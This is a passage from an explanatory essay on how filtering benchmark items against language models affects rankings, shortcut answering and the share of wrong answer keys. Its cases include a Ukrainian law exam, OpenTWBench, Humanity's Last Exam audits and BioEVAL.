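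The exam and its key have been public since July 2024, so models may have memorised some of it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce its wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the items. But when the question was hidden, they did no better on those items than on others. This is reasonable evidence against memorisation as the main explanation for these two models' blind scores. The check did not include GPT-5.6, which had the highest blind score.

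### Recognising the law without the question

It is debatable whether choosing a plausible statement of law is a shortcut. A model has to know something about Ukraine's civil code to tell "minor everyday transactions", the phrase used in the code, from "various everyday transactions". Matching text is not enough. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. Exactly one option's opening words appeared verbatim in only 19.6% of items, and that option was correct in 65% of those items. GPT-5.6 did much better than this search could, so it probably has a broader sense of what Ukrainian law says, which is useful to a judge.

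But a judge also has to apply the right rule to the case. If three of the options are not real law, a candidate can choose the fourth without considering the question. The exam then measures knowledge of the law but not the ability to apply it, and the official score doesn't separate the two.

Ovcharov tried to repair the test by replacing the wrong options in 197 items with right answers to other questions, so that every option was a genuine statement of law. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which suggests that it had been recognising real law. With the question visible, its score fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Sonnet could therefore answer most of the questions properly, and used the plausibility of the options mainly when it couldn't see the question. Ovcharov didn't report the same experiment for GPT-5.6.

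Ovcharov rejects this repair because a score far below chance can also be exploited, by avoiding the option the model picks. But with four options, choosing at random among the three that Sonnet didn't pick would be right (100 − 16.8) / 3 = 27.7% of the time, barely better than the 25% from guessing among all four. The repair therefore seems better than Ovcharov suggests, at least against Sonnet.

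Another approach is to write options that mean nothing on their own. LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, includes items with options such as "i and iii", which refer to numbered statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on these without the questions and 80.8% with them. This format should also make guessing hard for stronger models, because the options contain no law to recognise. It also removes the need to decide whether recognition counts as knowledge. Ovcharov has no results for lawyers who saw only the options, so it is unclear whether people could guess the answers to the original exam as easily as models can.

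### Questions that at least one model missed

A milder filter had less effect on the comparison between models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, which a language model had drafted from a collection of articles. They gave the full questions to seven models and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong.

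They repeated this selection with one model left out at a time, to test whether it was fair to a model not used in it. The table shows the six models for which they report results.

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Questions selected by the other six models | Questions selected by all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
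| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% |

The order hardly changes. Nemotron-Super and Gemma-3 swap places in the middle column, but they were less than a point apart to begin with.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the filter could hardly have changed the order. It removed 969 questions, all of which every model in the group had answered correctly. Each of those models therefore lost exactly 969 right answers, and its new score is

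(its right answers on the full set − 969) / 1,696.

Removing the questions that every model in a group got right can't change the order of the models within that group, because each loses the same number of right answers. A model outside the group can change places only if it missed some of those questions, and a model of similar ability won't miss many. Phang and colleagues' filters removed questions that were easy for one particular model, which is much more likely to change a ranking.

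Even here, the six models used to select the questions were at a small disadvantage. Each scored lower in the last column than in the middle one, by 0.8 to 6.0 points. The whole difference comes from questions that only the model in that row had missed, of which there were 191 for Llama-3.3-70B. A new model compared with Llama on the finished benchmark would have a small advantage, because nobody searched for the questions that only the new model gets wrong.

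The finished benchmark did not stay difficult for long. Huang and colleagues fixed their original group of seven models on 24 August 2026, and the highest score in that group was 74.6%. By 14 October they had results for 108 models, of which 22 had beaten that score and the best had reached 91.6%. They point out that the questions still separate models well, even though the original range of scores no longer covers the best ones.

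None of this contradicts Ovcharov's result. Huang and colleagues measured whether the models kept the same order, not whether a new model could answer the selected questions from the options alone. A benchmark can rank models sensibly even if it contains artefacts that the better models use more.

### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

Selecting the items that a model misses also selects items whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of a dataset's 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It misses 95 of those. If it never gives the wrong answer recorded in a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on all 50 of the items with wrong keys. Keeping only the items marked wrong leaves 145, of which 50, or 34%, have wrong keys.

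In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys in the original dataset and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound items, the share of wrong keys among the misses is

*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. The table keeps the original error rate at 5%.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items missed | Miskeyed items kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
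|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

Human checking can greatly reduce these shares. If checkers in the 90% case catch 40 of the 50 wrong keys, ten remain among 105 items, or about 10%. But the items left for them to check are the hardest ones, on which they are most likely to make mistakes.

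Real filtered data show a similar pattern. Five people labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI item in the sets that Phang and colleagues filtered. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round. It was lower on the items AFLite kept, and tended to fall further as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues caution that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. Some sentences are ambiguous, and people may disagree about them for good reasons. Scoring a model against the majority label is still a poor way to treat such items, and they make up more of a filtered test.

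### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used models as a filter on a much larger scale. The exam's 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level or above, cover over a hundred subjects and came from nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the exam and offered $500,000 in prizes.

Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields but did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

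The calculation above applies here too, except that the contributors were experts and presumably made few mistakes. Any mistake in the answer key still helped a question to pass. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong key, those 2,100 attempts could have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The true share of mistakes is unknown, and some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question.

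In the first published results, the four models in the main filter scored only 2.7% to 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues say is partly by design. Four models that had not taken part in the filtering scored 3.0% to 13.4% (two of them on the text-only questions), so the disadvantage to the filtering models can't account for most of the difficulty.

In July 2025 Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits. Before the release, they had experts check two samples of 200 questions and let the question writers defend their answers. After the first sample, they removed or revised other questions with similar faults, and from the second they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

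For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, a rule that Phan and colleagues say is close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and 30% therefore seems to come from how many experts must object. Phan and colleagues argue that several reviewers are necessary because one sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the author's answer. That is a good reason not to rely on a single objector, but it also means that even experts find it hard to tell whether some of the answers are right.

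Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba (2026) then went through the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They drew on outside experts and repeated attempts by models, and their own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. More than 668 of the 2,500 original answers may have been right, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which isn't scored, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound.

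The repairs raised models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 points, according to the paper's summary, though its detailed results range from 7.8 to 11.5. The table shows four of the models, all tested on text-only questions. The last two columns cover the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer key.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
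|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These results also give a rough idea of how many questions had a fault that affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam and 38.04 points on the changed questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions would make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models in the detailed results. These estimates are well above Phan and colleagues' 15.4%, but Zhai and colleagues also corrected unclear wording and notation, so not every change means that the original answer key was wrong.

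The calculation about wrong keys also implies that the miskeyed questions, once corrected, should be easier than the rest. A sound question passed the filter because it was hard for models, but a miskeyed one could pass however easy it was. All seven models did score at least slightly higher on the repaired questions than on the whole repaired exam.

Some of the gain of 30 to 40 points on the changed questions may instead come from models' help with the repairs. Models proposed answers and corrected versions, and experts made the final choice. If the experts leaned towards answers that models had suggested, similar models would score well on those questions. Zhai and colleagues don't report a version made without models' help.

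The seven models ranked in the same order before and after the repairs, apart from a tie that the repairs broke, so using the original exam to choose between them would have led to much the same decision. However, the faults made every model look less capable than it was, so the original exam overstated how far the models were from expert level.

### Using models to find faulty items

Extreme scores can also help researchers find faulty items to remove. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) built a bioengineering benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions from 22 research groups. Experts reviewed the questions before any model was tested. After testing, the researchers took the questions with the highest and lowest accuracy, 40 in all, and had experts from other groups check them without knowing which had scored high and which low.

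The experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, although an earlier expert review had passed them, and Ye and colleagues left those 21 out of the reported scores. This isn't an error rate for hard questions, because the 40 included the easiest ones and a flagged question doesn't necessarily have a wrong answer key. The other 340 questions did not get the same second check, so it is also unclear how much more common faults were among the hardest and easiest questions. If BioEVAL had kept only the questions that models missed, any faulty questions among the hardest would have made up a larger share of the test.

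### What a harder test leaves out

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued more broadly in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities a benchmark is supposed to measure. Filtering against a model can remove whole kinds of item that the task requires but the model already handles well, leaving a test that over-represents the model's weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl wanted researchers to concentrate on better-designed tasks, more reliable labels, larger test sets and ways of discouraging social bias in models.

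In Kaushik and colleagues' reading comprehension study, writers trying to fool BERT asked far fewer questions beginning with "when". A test made only of questions that fooled BERT would give little evidence of whether a model can find a date. This matters less for a test whose stated purpose is to find failures, but a great deal if people read the score as a measure of reading ability.

The Dynabench paper, published the same month, accepted that adversarial writing could produce unnatural data. It recommended combining such data with ordinary data, preferably text that people had written for other purposes, so that a benchmark would cover both typical and worst cases. This answers the objection about coverage as long as researchers report the two scores separately, because a single average would depend on how many items of each kind the benchmark included. Adding ordinary data does not correct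 wrong answer keys in the adversarial part.

*Is Your Benchmark Truly Adversarial?* (2024), by Yoo Yeon Sung and colleagues, proposes a measure called AdvScore, which counts an item as adversarial only if people are more likely than models to answer it correctly. The researchers estimate these probabilities with item response theory, a statistical method that infers the skill of each person or model and the difficulty of each item from the same set of answers. AdvScore also accounts for how well an item separates skilled answerers from unskilled ones, and it helps identify poor items. Sung and colleagues applied it to 9,347 human answers and the answers of ten language models. A dataset's score can fall as models improve, so researchers can use it to tell when the dataset is out of date.

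This requirement would exclude most miskeyed items, since people who know the right answer would also disagree with the key. It would have drawn attention to AFLite's effect on SNLI, where people scored about ten points lower on the filtered items than on the originals. But it is better suited to tasks that many people can do. Very few people could answer a typical question in Humanity's Last Exam, so researchers would need several specialists for each subject, and the disputes over the exam's chemistry and biology answers suggest that even specialists would often disagree.

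A test selected for models' mistakes also cannot show that people are better than models. The selection itself lowers models' scores more than people's, as with AFLite's version of SNLI. If a person and a model each answer 90% of a large set of items correctly and make unrelated mistakes, the model scores 0% on the items it missed, while the person still scores 90% on them. To compare models with people fairly, researchers need to choose items without looking at either side's answers.
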